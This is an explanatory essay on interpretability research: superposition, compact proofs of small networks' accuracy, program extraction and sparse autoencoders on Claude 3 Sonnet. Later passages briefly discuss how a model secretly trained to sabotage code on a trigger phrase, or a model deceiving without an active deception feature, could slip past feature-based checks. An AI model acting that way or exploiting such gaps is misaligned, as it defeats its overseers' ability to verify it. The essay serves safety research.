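Suppose researchers have found all the features of a network. There are 1,000, each either on or off, and together they determine one output, such as the score of one possible next word. The features have 2^1000 possible combinations, or about 10^301. How the features interact determines how long a description must be to predict the output for every combination.

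| Effect of the features on the output | Entries needed |
|---|---|
| Each feature adds a fixed amount | 1,000 |
| Each pair also has a joint effect | 1,000 + 499,500 = 500,500 |
| Each group of three does too | 166,667,500 |
| Every combination has its own unrelated effect | about 10^301 |

In the first case, the features make the description far shorter. Anyone with the 1,000 entries can calculate the output for any combination, including those that have never occurred. Adding up the positive entries gives the highest output across all 2^1000 combinations. With pairs, the description is still short enough to store easily, but finding the highest output is NP-hard in general, so a compact description doesn't make every question about a network easy to answer. In the last case, the features don't shorten the description at all.

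If few features are on at once, there are fewer combinations, but there can still be too many to list. With at most ten of the 1,000 on, there are about 2.7 × 10^23 combinations, which the imaginary machine from the first section could list in three days. With at most twenty on, there are more than 10^41, and the machine would again need many times the age of the universe. The main benefit is that each case becomes readable. To explain the output when ten features are on, a person has to look at ten single effects and 45 pairs instead of half a million entries.

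A short program can describe some networks that a table of single and pairwise effects cannot. For example, one line of code can describe a network that outputs 1 when an odd number of its 1,000 features are on. The table can't capture this rule because switching any feature changes the output, whatever the state of the other 999. Such rules are a reason to compare networks with programs as well as with sums. But someone has to find the rule, and a trained network is not guaranteed to have one.

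Olah's argument thus assumes that trained networks have features, that only a few are active at a time, and that their interactions are limited or follow rules people can discover. The second assumption is plausible for language, because most words in most texts have nothing to do with music, say, or Martin Luther King. The third is more worrying. If the activations were only a sum of features for colours and shapes, "a red circle and a blue square" would produce the same sum as "a blue circle and a red square", so a network that distinguishes them must also record which colour goes with which shape. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) examines how networks might do this and how it could complicate the search for features.

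### Superposition

Dividing the activations would be simple if each feature had its own neuron. Some neurons in image classifiers come close to this, for example by responding only to curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

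The smallest example has two features and one neuron. The neuron's value is 1 if the first feature is present and −1 if the second is. This works as long as the two never occur together. If they do, the values cancel and the neuron's value is 0, the same as when neither is present.

With two neurons, a network can store five features as directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Number the corners in order, and let the two neurons' values be the horizontal and vertical coordinates. To read a feature, the next layer measures how far the activations extend in that feature's direction. The readings are not clean, because the directions are not at right angles to one another:

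| Features present | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The unwanted readings are called interference. When only feature 1 is present, the network can remove them by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying a ReLU. When features 1 and 3 are both present, the same step leaves only feature 2, which is absent from the input. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if features rarely occur together.

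The pentagon also shows why reading one neuron at a time fails. If feature 1 points along the horizontal axis, the horizontal neuron responds to all five features. Its value is −0.81 for both features 3 and 4, and only the other neuron's value distinguishes them. A researcher who watched only the horizontal neuron would see it respond to unrelated inputs, although the features are distinct.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. In another experiment, networks with 40 neurons learned to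 calculate the absolute values of up to 100 features. When the features were rare enough, every neuron helped with the calculations for many of them. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the features themselves and that it is unclear how much carries over to real networks.

In theory, a layer can store a very large number of features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider a layer that stores m features, of which at most k are active at once, and require that a weighted sum of the neurons can approximately recover each feature. They prove that a number of neurons proportional to k² × log m is enough, and that no arrangement can do much better. The total error stays within the permitted limit if each of the k active features contributes at most 1/k of that limit. Squaring the number of features therefore only doubles the number of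 neurons needed, but doubling the number active at once quadruples it. The proof does not show how many features any trained network actually stores.

If superposition is common, researchers have to find the directions before they can interpret them, and sparse autoencoders are the main tool for this. Elhage and colleagues hope that a complete list of features would eventually let researchers make claims about all of a network's behaviour, for instance that it contains no mechanism for deliberate deception. Such a claim would be closer to a proof over all inputs than to a test on some of them.

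### Objections to the program analogy

Lewis Smith argues against this hope in his 2024 essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He accepts that networks represent some features as directions, but doubts that they represent everything this way or that every direction has a meaning people can state in isolation. A program's loop counter, for example, has a definite role but corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so studying only which inputs change it would reveal little. Smith also points to chess programs that choose a move after searching many possible continuations. The reason for the choice lies in the whole search, and no single variable has to represent it. Similarly, a network might deceive people without having a feature for deception.

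The loop counter is not much of a problem for Olah, because he holds that a variable gets its meaning from the operations that use it. It is a problem for researchers who label features only by the inputs that activate them. The chess example is a more serious problem for Olah. His analogy still holds, because a short program can describe a search, but a list of variables would not show what the search will choose. Smith concludes that looking for features can uncover worrying behaviour, but that a list without any worrying features is poor evidence that a network is safe.

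Other researchers have found features that are not single directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues report in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes up two dimensions. This suits calendar arithmetic, because adding three days means moving three-sevenths of the way round, which takes Friday to Monday. When the researchers moved a model's activations along the circle, its answers changed as predicted, which showed that the model uses the circle. Describing the days as seven separate directions would miss the order that the arithmetic depends on.

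The hypothesis can be relaxed to allow this. Olah discusses multidimensional features in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), and a variable in a program can also hold a pair of numbers. But relaxing the hypothesis risks making it impossible to refute. As Lee and colleagues point out, no counterexample can disprove the claim that *some* features are directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features are directions "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some features well. For Olah's purposes, it matters more whether the pieces can be understood separately than whether they are directions.

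A more basic objection is that a finite description may still be incomprehensible. The parameters already describe the network completely, and nobody can read them. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on simple tasks and translated each one into a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The translation is faithful if a normalisation step in the network is close enough to linear, but the program's length grows exponentially with the number of layers. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a text, the program was 16,201,616 lines long.

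Huang and colleagues then removed everything that made little difference to the network's answers, which left three lines. These lines count how often each character occurs and choose the most frequent one, whatever the length of the text. For eight of the 11 tasks in one group, the researchers had networks that also worked on inputs longer than any in their training, and the method found short programs for these networks. It failed on networks that could not handle longer inputs. The researchers accepted a program if it matched the network on at least 90 per cent of randomly drawn inputs, so an accepted program can still differ from the network on some inputs.

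Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, compare networks that started as programs with trained networks. GPT-6 Astra, a language model made by OpenAI, had written the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout, without training it. Astra and a second language model each translated this network back into Python code by analysing its weights, without running it. Both versions chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Astra did much worse with networks that the researchers had trained on three new games. It could usually tell where objects appear on the board, but mostly missed the rules. In Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but not the action that hits the moles.

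The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Astra could use Python to analyse the Breakout network but had no tools for the trained ones. The networks' weights are also very different. Only about 4 per cent of the written network's weights are set, many of them large enough to work as on/off switches, whereas training by a standard method gives nearly every weight a small value.

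## Max-of-K: an interpretation that shortens a proof

If people can read a network like a program, as Olah proposes, an explanation of the network should let them prove a fact about every input with less work than running the network on each one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small networks, worked out how the networks reach their answers, and measured how much that knowledge shortened a proof of the networks' accuracy.

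### Choosing the largest of four numbers

The Max-of-K task is to output the largest of K whole numbers. In the main experiment K is 4 and the numbers range from 0 to 63, so there are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The team chose this size so that they could run a network on every input and compare the proofs with its true accuracy. The networks are transformers with a single attention step and no ordinary units after it. The team trained 151 of them from different random weights, each on less than 2.5 per cent of the possible inputs. Their average accuracy over all inputs is 99.92 per cent.

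The network produces its output at the last position in the list, where it scores each number from 0 to 63 and outputs the one with the highest score. Before scoring the numbers, it calculates an attention score for each of the four positions. It raises e to the power of each attention score and divides each result by their total, which gives four weights that add up to 1. It then takes in information from each position in proportion to its weight.

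Gross and colleagues found that a position's attention score depends almost entirely on the size of the number there. The score rises by 1.236 on average when the number goes up by one, so each number gets e^1.236 ≈ 3.44 times as much attention as the number one smaller. The network then copies what it attends to. When one number gets all the attention, its own score as an answer rises by about 21.7 points more than the average score of the other answers.

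When the input is 5, 23, 40, 38, the 38 gets 1/3.44² ≈ 0.084 times as much attention as the 40, and the other two numbers get less than a billionth as much. The attention weights are therefore about 92 per cent for 40 and 8 per cent for 38. Copying puts the answer 40 about 20 points above a typical answer and the answer 38 less than 2 points above it, so the network outputs 40.

The input 39, 40, 39, 39 is harder. The 40 gets 53 per cent of the attention and the three 39s share the rest, so 40 leads by only 1.5 points. The last number also affects the output without passing through attention, typically by about 2.5 points, which can matter when the numbers are this close. Copying also becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only 2,401 of the 16.8 million inputs consist entirely of such numbers.

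The team checked the explanation by examining the 64-by-64 table of attention scores, which has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. The table is very nearly rank one, meaning that every row is nearly a multiple of the same row. Its main pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next one. The team also ablated, or removed, the effect of position on attention. This left the average accuracy at 99.93 per cent, so the order of the numbers hardly matters.

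### Turning the explanation into a proof

Each proof shows that the network's accuracy over all inputs is at least some number b. It consists of a general argument and a calculation. The argument shows that, for any network of this design, the calculation never overstates the accuracy. Running the calculation on a particular network's weights gives b. Since the calculation is by far the longer part, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

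Brute force needs no explanation of the network. The calculation runs all 16.8 million inputs, and b is the exact accuracy.

A shorter proof starts by splitting the network into paths. One path determines where the network attends, another determines what it copies, and the direct path carries the last number to the output. The effects of each path fit into a few tables that the proof calculates once. Attention produces a weighted average, so if the largest number is 40 and the last is 38, a mixture of 5 and 23 in the other positions cannot do more harm than the worse of the two would do alone. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64^3 = 262,144 such combinations, so the team calls this the cubic proof. It also assumes the order of the numbers that is worst for the network instead of checking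 every order.

All these proofs assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Researchers who test an explanation usually set the unexplained parts to zero or to an average value. A proof has to set them to the values that would do the most damage, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. If the model still gives the right answer with those values, it will give the right answer whatever the unexplained parts actually do.

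The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Numbers far below the largest get almost no attention, so it hardly matters which ones they are. The proof sets a gap, treats all numbers at least that far below the largest as a group, and assumes the worst case for the harm done by copying one of them. It counts any input with a number inside the gap as an error. With a gap of 5 for every input, the proof would count 23 per cent of inputs as errors even if the network were perfect, but the team's method can use different gaps for different kinds of input.

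Taking the worst case of each path separately causes further losses. Suppose one path adds 10 points to the right answer when the largest number is high and subtracts 10 when it is low, while another path does the opposite. The two always cancel, but their separate worst cases add up to −20. The team's "mean+diff trick" reduces this loss by moving the average effect of one path into the other before taking the worst cases. In this example, both worst cases become zero.

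### What the shorter proofs guarantee

Gross and colleagues tried 102 versions of these proofs on every network. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for some of them:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.953 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 2^21 | 0.349 | 2^13 |
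| Sub-cubic with a simplified direct path | 2^21 | 0.633 | 2^13 |
| The same with a cruder limit on the error from simplifying | 2^21 | 0.0000034 | 2^13 |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still guarantees that the networks are correct on at least 95.3 per cent of inputs. Brute force shows that they get only 0.08 per cent wrong, so they handle almost all of the remaining 4.7 per cent correctly, but the proof cannot confirm this. The sub-cubic proof is another 16 times shorter and leaves 30 per cent of inputs uncertified.

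The guarantee in the last row is vacuous, since it covers only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. The proofs in the last two rows both replace the table for the direct path with a simpler, low-rank table, and differ only in how they bound the resulting error. The better method bounds how much the error can change the difference between two answers' scores, since only that difference determines which answer scores higher.

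The "unexplained dimensions" count the numbers that someone would still have to look up to predict the network's output if the structure described in the proof is right. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 scores for each of 64^4 inputs, or 2^30 numbers. The cubic proof needs three tables of 64 by 64 entries and two of 64 by 4, or 12,800 numbers (about 2^14). The measure therefore shows how much of the network a proof treats as a black box, but not whether the assumed structure fits the network well.

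For proofs that treat the table of attention scores as rank one, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose table was closer to rank one. In one group of these proofs, this closeness accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantee (R² = 0.41). Gross and colleagues conclude that if two explanations lead to proofs of the same length, the one with the higher guarantee is more faithful to the network.

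For four numbers, these shortcuts are unnecessary because an ordinary computer can check every input. With 20 numbers, there are 64^20 ≈ 1.3 × 10^36 inputs, and the imaginary machine from the first section would need about three times the age of the universe to run them all. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of 88.4 per cent on average. The team could only estimate the true accuracy by sampling, which gave about 99.5 per cent.

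This is good evidence that understanding a network can replace most of the work of checking its inputs, but it comes from a task with a one-word specification and a network with a single step. Researchers also had to find the mechanism and write the general argument themselves, whereas general-purpose verifiers such as those for ACAS Xu need only the network and the property. Their understanding was also incomplete. Gross and colleagues found no way to confirm with little computation that the network copies numbers correctly, so all their proofs still calculate the full copying table.

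### Small errors that compound

Gross and colleagues report that they met their main obstacle when they tried to shorten the proof further. The table of attention scores is the product of four smaller tables, or matrices. Treating the full table as rank one causes only a small error, but multiplying the matrices to get that table takes many operations. Simplifying each matrix first and bounding each error takes fewer.

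Each of these errors is also small, but the proof contains no information about how they combine, so its bound on the total error has to cover the case where they reinforce one another at every multiplication. That bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee trivial. The only way the team knew to rule out such reinforcement was to multiply the matrices, which was the work they were trying to avoid.

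The worst case can be much larger than the typical case. If 1,000 unexplained effects each add or subtract 0.01 at random, the size of their total is usually around 0.3, but if they all have the same sign, it is 10. In a deep network, the errors from one layer also pass through the next. If each layer can at most double an incoming error, a proof that uses no other information must allow for growth by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15, after 50 layers. Actual errors may grow much less, because they rarely line up with the direction that a layer amplifies most, but a proof would have to show this for every layer.

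Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short reason why the errors don't compound. If so, better interpretability tools would not solve the problem. All their networks had one layer, so they have not measured whether the problem grows with depth. It is reasonable to predict that it does, because slack accumulates from layer to layer in the bounds that general-purpose verifiers calculate. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for estimates based on typical cases instead of worst cases.

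### Adding numbers around a circle

The Max-of-K networks lack the blocks of ReLUs that make up much of an ordinary transformer. ReLUs make a network hard to compress because they prevent consecutive layers from being merged into one, which is always possible when the layers only multiply and add.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a block of 512 ReLUs in networks that add two numbers modulo 59. Sums wrap around as on a clock with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 gives 70 − 59 = 11. Earlier researchers had found what the block does by running it on all 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers, but they had not worked out how it does this.

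The network represents the numbers as points spaced evenly around a circle. If neighbouring numbers are 6.1 degrees apart, 40 lies at 244 degrees and 30 at 183 degrees. The network averages the two points, and the result lies in the direction halfway between them, at 213.6 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 427 degrees, which is 67 degrees past a full turn, the position of 11. So the block of ReLUs only has to double an angle. The main network that Yip and colleagues examined does this on four circles at once, on which neighbouring numbers are 12, 18, 21 and 22 steps of 6.1 degrees apart.

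Each ReLU responds most strongly to inputs in one direction, φ, and pushes the output in the direction 2φ. The directions of the different ReLUs are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up their effects is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with many thin rectangles, and the exact area is

∫ max(0, cos(s − φ)) × cos(t − 2φ) dφ = (2/3) × cos(t − 2s)

where φ runs once around the circle, s is the direction of the averaged point, and t is the position of a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when t = 2s, which is the correct answer.

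This formula makes it possible to bound the block's error without running the block on any input. The difference between the rectangles and the exact area depends on how widely spaced the ReLUs' directions are and how steep the curve can be. One pass through the ReLUs is enough to calculate a bound that holds for every pair of numbers. For the four circles, Yip and colleagues proved that the error is at most 48 to 70 per cent of the average size of the correct value. The actual errors were 3 to 5 per cent.

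A limit below 100 per cent shows that the formula captures something real about the block, but it doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy for the network's answers. The rectangles are too crowded in some places and too sparse in others, and these errors partly cancel, which is one reason the limit is loose. Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate the cancellation without a lot of computation, which is much the same difficulty as in Max-of-K.

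They repeated the analysis on 151 networks with different random starting weights. In 100 of them, every ReLU read from and wrote to the same circle, as the explanation requires, and they calculated limits for these networks. The 100 networks had 358 circles in total, and on 295 of these the actual errors were below 10 per cent. The median limit for these circles was 40 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for a naive calculation.

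The team also found a gap in the explanation. The network's scores should be weak when two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of a circle, because their average lies near the centre and has almost no direction. The actual scores were not weak in these cases. A formula that included this weakness explained 86 per cent of the variation in the scores, whereas one without it explained 98 per cent. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker signal in most of the ReLUs. This signal uses a circle with steps twice as large and strengthens the correct answer exactly when the two numbers are nearly opposite.

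Several explanations of a network can look right, so researchers need a way to grade them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two groups of researchers gave apparently valid but contradictory explanations of the same network. The paper compares four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity, and calls compact proofs a promising approach. Jaburi isn't a neutral judge, since he contributed part of a proof to the paper by Gross and colleagues, but the reasoning is sound because a proof measures both how short an explanation is and how well it fits.

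### Extracting a program and verifying that instead

Another option is to translate the network into an ordinary program and prove things about the program. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) automated the translation for small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next.

Their method, MIPS, looks for the smallest network that learns a task perfectly, then simplifies that network's weights, records its hidden states and groups them into clusters. If the clusters correspond to bits or whole numbers, the network's behaviour can be written as lookup tables, and MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables.

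The hidden states of a network that adds binary numbers formed four clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carry. The resulting Python program works through the digits as people do on paper. At each step, it reads the two new digits and the carry. It writes 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had excluded tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so all the failures were in extraction. In some cases, noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup tables, and MIPS couldn't find a formula that fitted them. In others, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network stored information as continuous quantities that don't form clusters. MIPS also failed to extract a program to track the largest number so far, a task closely related to Max-of-K.

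The team translated the addition program by hand into Dafny, a programming language with tools for proving that programs meet their specifications. They then proved that it correctly adds any two 10-digit binary numbers. Testing all of the pairs, about a million, would also have worked, but the example shows how well existing tools handle a program once somebody has extracted one.

The proof covers only the program, however, and the network has only passed a test on 65,536 random examples. To extend the proof to the network, someone would have to show that the network and the program agree on every input. One way would be to draw a boundary around each cluster and prove that, from any hidden state inside it, each possible pair of digits leads to a state inside the right cluster's boundary. Addition has four clusters and four pairs of digits, which makes 16 cases, and each looks small enough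 for a general-purpose verifier. One would also have to prove that the network outputs the right digit from every state inside each boundary. The network would then agree with the program at every step, however long the numbers were.

Alternatively, one could discard the network and run the program, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. Whether the program matches the network would then no longer matter, but the program would have to do everything people wanted the network for. That is realistic for binary addition, where the hidden state is just two numbers. A program extracted from a larger network would probably only approximate it. To apply a proof about the program to the network, one would then have to bound how far the two can disagree, and would face the same compounding errors as Gross and colleagues.

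## Splitting a language model's activations into features

Researchers could work out the Max-of-K networks by hand because each has only one task. A language model has so many uses that nobody could guess its variables in advance, so researchers need a method that proposes candidates automatically. The best-known method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list.

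### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose a layer has 512 neurons and uses superposition to store 4,096 features. Its 512 activations do not determine how strongly each feature is present, because many combinations of features would produce the same activations. If only a few features are active at once, one can recover them by looking for the combination that produces the activations with the fewest features. Finding that combination exactly is NP-hard, so a sparse autoencoder approximates it.

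It has two parts. The encoder calculates the strength of each feature. For feature 1, the formula is

f₁ = max(0, e₁ · x + b₁)

where x is the layer's list of activations, e₁ is a list of weights and b₁ is a bias. The dot means that the encoder multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. The max is a ReLU, so a feature's strength is never negative and is often exactly zero.

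The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the strengths:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here d₁ is the direction of feature 1, and c is a list of constants. Training adjusts all the weights, biases and directions to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible, on average, over a very large sample of activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the loss is

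|x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the real and the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty for using features, and the constant λ sets its weight. The penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its direction, which is |d₁| for the first feature. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would reduce the penalty without changing the rebuilt activations.

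A small example has a layer with three neurons and a list of four features. A recipe in French produces the activations (2, 3, 4). All the directions have length 1, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, every bias is −0.5, and c is zero.

| Feature | Direction | Total before the ReLU | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0, 0) | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cooking | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
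| Law | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| Football | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | −1.2 − 0.5 = −1.7 | 0 |

The decoder adds 1.5 times the first direction to 4.5 times the second and gets (1.5, 2.7, 3.6), so two named features now represent three numbers that had no meaning individually.

The result is slightly wrong, with a squared error of 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.5. If λ is 1, the penalty is 1.5 + 4.5 = 6, so the loss is 6.5. Strengths of 2 and 5 would rebuild the activations perfectly, but the loss would be 7. Training minimizes the loss, so it systematically underestimates the strengths. This is called shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believe it significantly harms the method.

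Training gives each feature a direction but no label. A person or a language model proposes the label later, after reading the texts that activate the feature most.

### A layer of 512 neurons

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed demonstration of the method at Anthropic in *Towards Monosemanticity*. As in Olah's proposal, they start from the problem that the volume of the space of internal states grows exponentially as models get larger, so they want to split the space into parts that people can understand separately.

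They studied a transformer with a single layer and 512 ReLU neurons, about the smallest language model that has this problem. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096. They chose a simple method because a more powerful algorithm might find features in the activations that the model's layers could not use.

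One feature responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13 per cent of the training data but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share is 98 per cent when the feature is strongly active and 25 per cent when it is barely active. The feature is also inactive on some Arabic text. In a random sample, it was off for the prefix "al-", and another feature was on instead. No single neuron would have revealed the Arabic-script feature, since the neuron that matches it best responds to a mixture of languages.

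The autoencoder is not given the model's output, so the team could use that output as an independent check. Setting the Arabic feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When the team held features at a high value and generated text with the model, the text matched the features' labels.

To find out whether typical features are as clear as this one, a member of the team rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation, because many neurons seem to have one meaning if one looks only at their strongest responses. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he couldn't form a guess about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. He was the only rater and covered only 162 features and neurons, but automatic tests also favoured features. Given a written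 explanation of a feature, a language model picked out the tokens that the feature makes more likely 74 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for neurons and 50 per cent for guessing.

Bricken and colleagues tested whether the features come only from patterns in the text. They shuffled the model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the resulting activations. Many of its features responded to a single token, and the team could make little sense of the others. The original features therefore depend partly on the model's trained weights.

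The share of the layer that the features explain is harder to measure. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's version worsened the model's predictions 21 per cent as much as deleting the layer did, so the features recovered 79 per cent of the layer's benefit. The largest set, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5 per cent. The team warns against reading much into these percentages, because it expects a long tail of features in which each further gain takes more features than the last.

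A longer list also changes the features themselves. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three did. One responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The third, which the team could not explain at first, responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384 features, there were many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They suspect that an ideal list exists and that shorter lists summarize it more coarsely, but they acknowledge that a "correct number of features" might not exist.

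### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was selling. They trained three autoencoders on activations from about halfway through the model's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then counted the features that were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the list | Never active | Features left |
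|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. These accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activations, a measure of how much the activations differ from one input to another.

Many features were much more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One responded to mistakes in computer code. It was active for a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and for division by zero, but not for the same misspelling in an English sentence. The team tested the feature's effect by steering, which means fixing a feature at a chosen value while the model runs. When they fixed it at three times its normal maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they fixed it at a large negative value, the model predicted the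 output that faulty code would have produced without the fault.

Another feature responds to functions that add, including functions that only call another function that adds. When the team fixed this feature at five times its maximum activation and gave the model a program that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum. The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the team fixed it at ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

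These tests are good evidence that the labels describe something the model uses, because the researchers chose the labels by looking at texts in which the features were active and then predicted what would happen in texts where they were not. But they picked the features for their clear meanings and often set their values far beyond any that occur naturally. Such steering shows what a feature can do, though it is weaker evidence about what the feature does at its normal strength, alongside other features.

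The same paper has the clearest evidence that the lists of features were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but even the longest list had features for only about 60 per cent of them. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the team found that whether an autoencoder learns a feature for a concept depends largely on how often the concept appears in the training text. A concept has roughly an even chance of getting its own feature if its share of that text is about one divided by the number of features in use. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a list with about a billion features in use to have that chance.

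A concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of other features. For example, the features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City. Still, Templeton and colleagues think their list of features is probably orders of magnitude too short, even for the one layer they studied. They estimate that finding every feature in every layer with these methods would take much more computing power than training the model did.

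### What a complete list would have to achieve

Elhage and colleagues had hoped that a complete list of features would support claims about everything a network does. Olah (2023) explains in *Interpretability Dreams* that people who work on safety want to be able to say that a model will never lie or manipulate, whereas machine learning normally deals with average performance on familiar data. He suggests that a complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over", but calls the idea vague and highly speculative. It has since become known as enumerative safety.

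Nobody will ever search all the texts of 1,000 tokens, but a computer could go through a list of 12 million features one by one. The imaginary machine from the first section could even check all the pairs of features, about 7 × 10^13, if checking a pair takes no more computation than its other checks. But going through the list would only replace a search of the states if the list covered everything in the activations, its labels stayed accurate on unusual inputs, and researchers knew everything that each feature causes.

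Coverage is the requirement furthest from being met. If the features explain 65 per cent of the variance, the part they miss is typically √0.35 ≈ 0.59 times as large as the variation they are meant to explain. Anyone trying to prove that the model never behaves in a certain way would have to assume the worst about this remainder, as Gross and colleagues did with the unexplained parts of their much smaller networks. With a remainder that large, the worst case would almost certainly include the behaviour to be ruled out.

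The features an autoencoder misses tend to be those for rare concepts, because it learns common ones first. Some of the behaviour that worries people is rare by design. For example, somebody could secretly train a model to sabotage code when it sees a particular phrase. If that phrase never occurs in the text used to train the autoencoder, nothing in training leads the autoencoder to learn a feature for it.

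More encouragingly, two results suggest that a feature's label can hold on inputs quite unlike the autoencoder's training data. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on text, but the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded to pictures of the bridge. A feature for security flaws in code responded to both flawed programs and general discussions of such flaws.

A feature's label can fail because the feature activates on texts that don't match the label, or because it stays inactive on texts that do. The research has mostly tested for the first failure. For each of a few features, the team asked a language model to judge about 1,000 texts that activate it, and the texts with strong activations nearly always matched the label. Testing for the second failure would require a fair sample of texts on the feature's subject, and the team found no good way to produce one. The second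 failure is more dangerous for a safety claim, because if a feature for deception is sometimes inactive while the model deceives, its inactivity can't rule out deception. The team also didn't search for inputs designed to make the labels fail.

Researchers know least about what the features cause. Templeton and colleagues could measure a feature's effect on a prediction by setting the feature to zero and running the model again, but this takes one run for each active feature at each position. A token with 300 active features also has 44,850 pairs of features that could have joint effects. An estimate that takes less computation, but assumes that effects add up, had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured effects in the cases where the team tried both. That is good enough for choosing which features to examine, but a guarantee would need a bound on the error. The features also come from one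 layer, and the team thinks that models spread some features over several layers, including later ones whose activations this autoencoder does not receive.

None of these conditions has been met for any production language model, and the published figures for coverage fall far short. Even a complete list of features might be too long for people to use. Olah's answer is that features may come in families. A vision model has many curve detectors that differ only in their angle, and one description covers them all. Some language models have neurons for a given word in a given language, which could form a family that varies by word and language. If most features belong to such families, people would only need to understand the families instead of their millions of members, much as they now study features instead of individual states. For language models, this is still mostly a hope.

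*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that some of what a network does may not correspond to any feature, and better autoencoders would not answer this objection either.

### Simple probes and unstable lists

In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent, a practical task for which even an incomplete list of features could be useful. A linear probe is a single direction that researchers fit to labelled examples, here harmful and harmless requests. It needs no list of features and takes very little compute.

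Comparing a probe with a classifier that uses only the features also helps show how complete the features are, because the probe's input includes whatever the autoencoder leaves out. If the probe is better at detecting harmful intent, the features either lack some of the relevant information or spread it out in a way that makes it hard for the classifier to use. Harmful intent is among the first things one would look for in a list of features meant to support safety claims.

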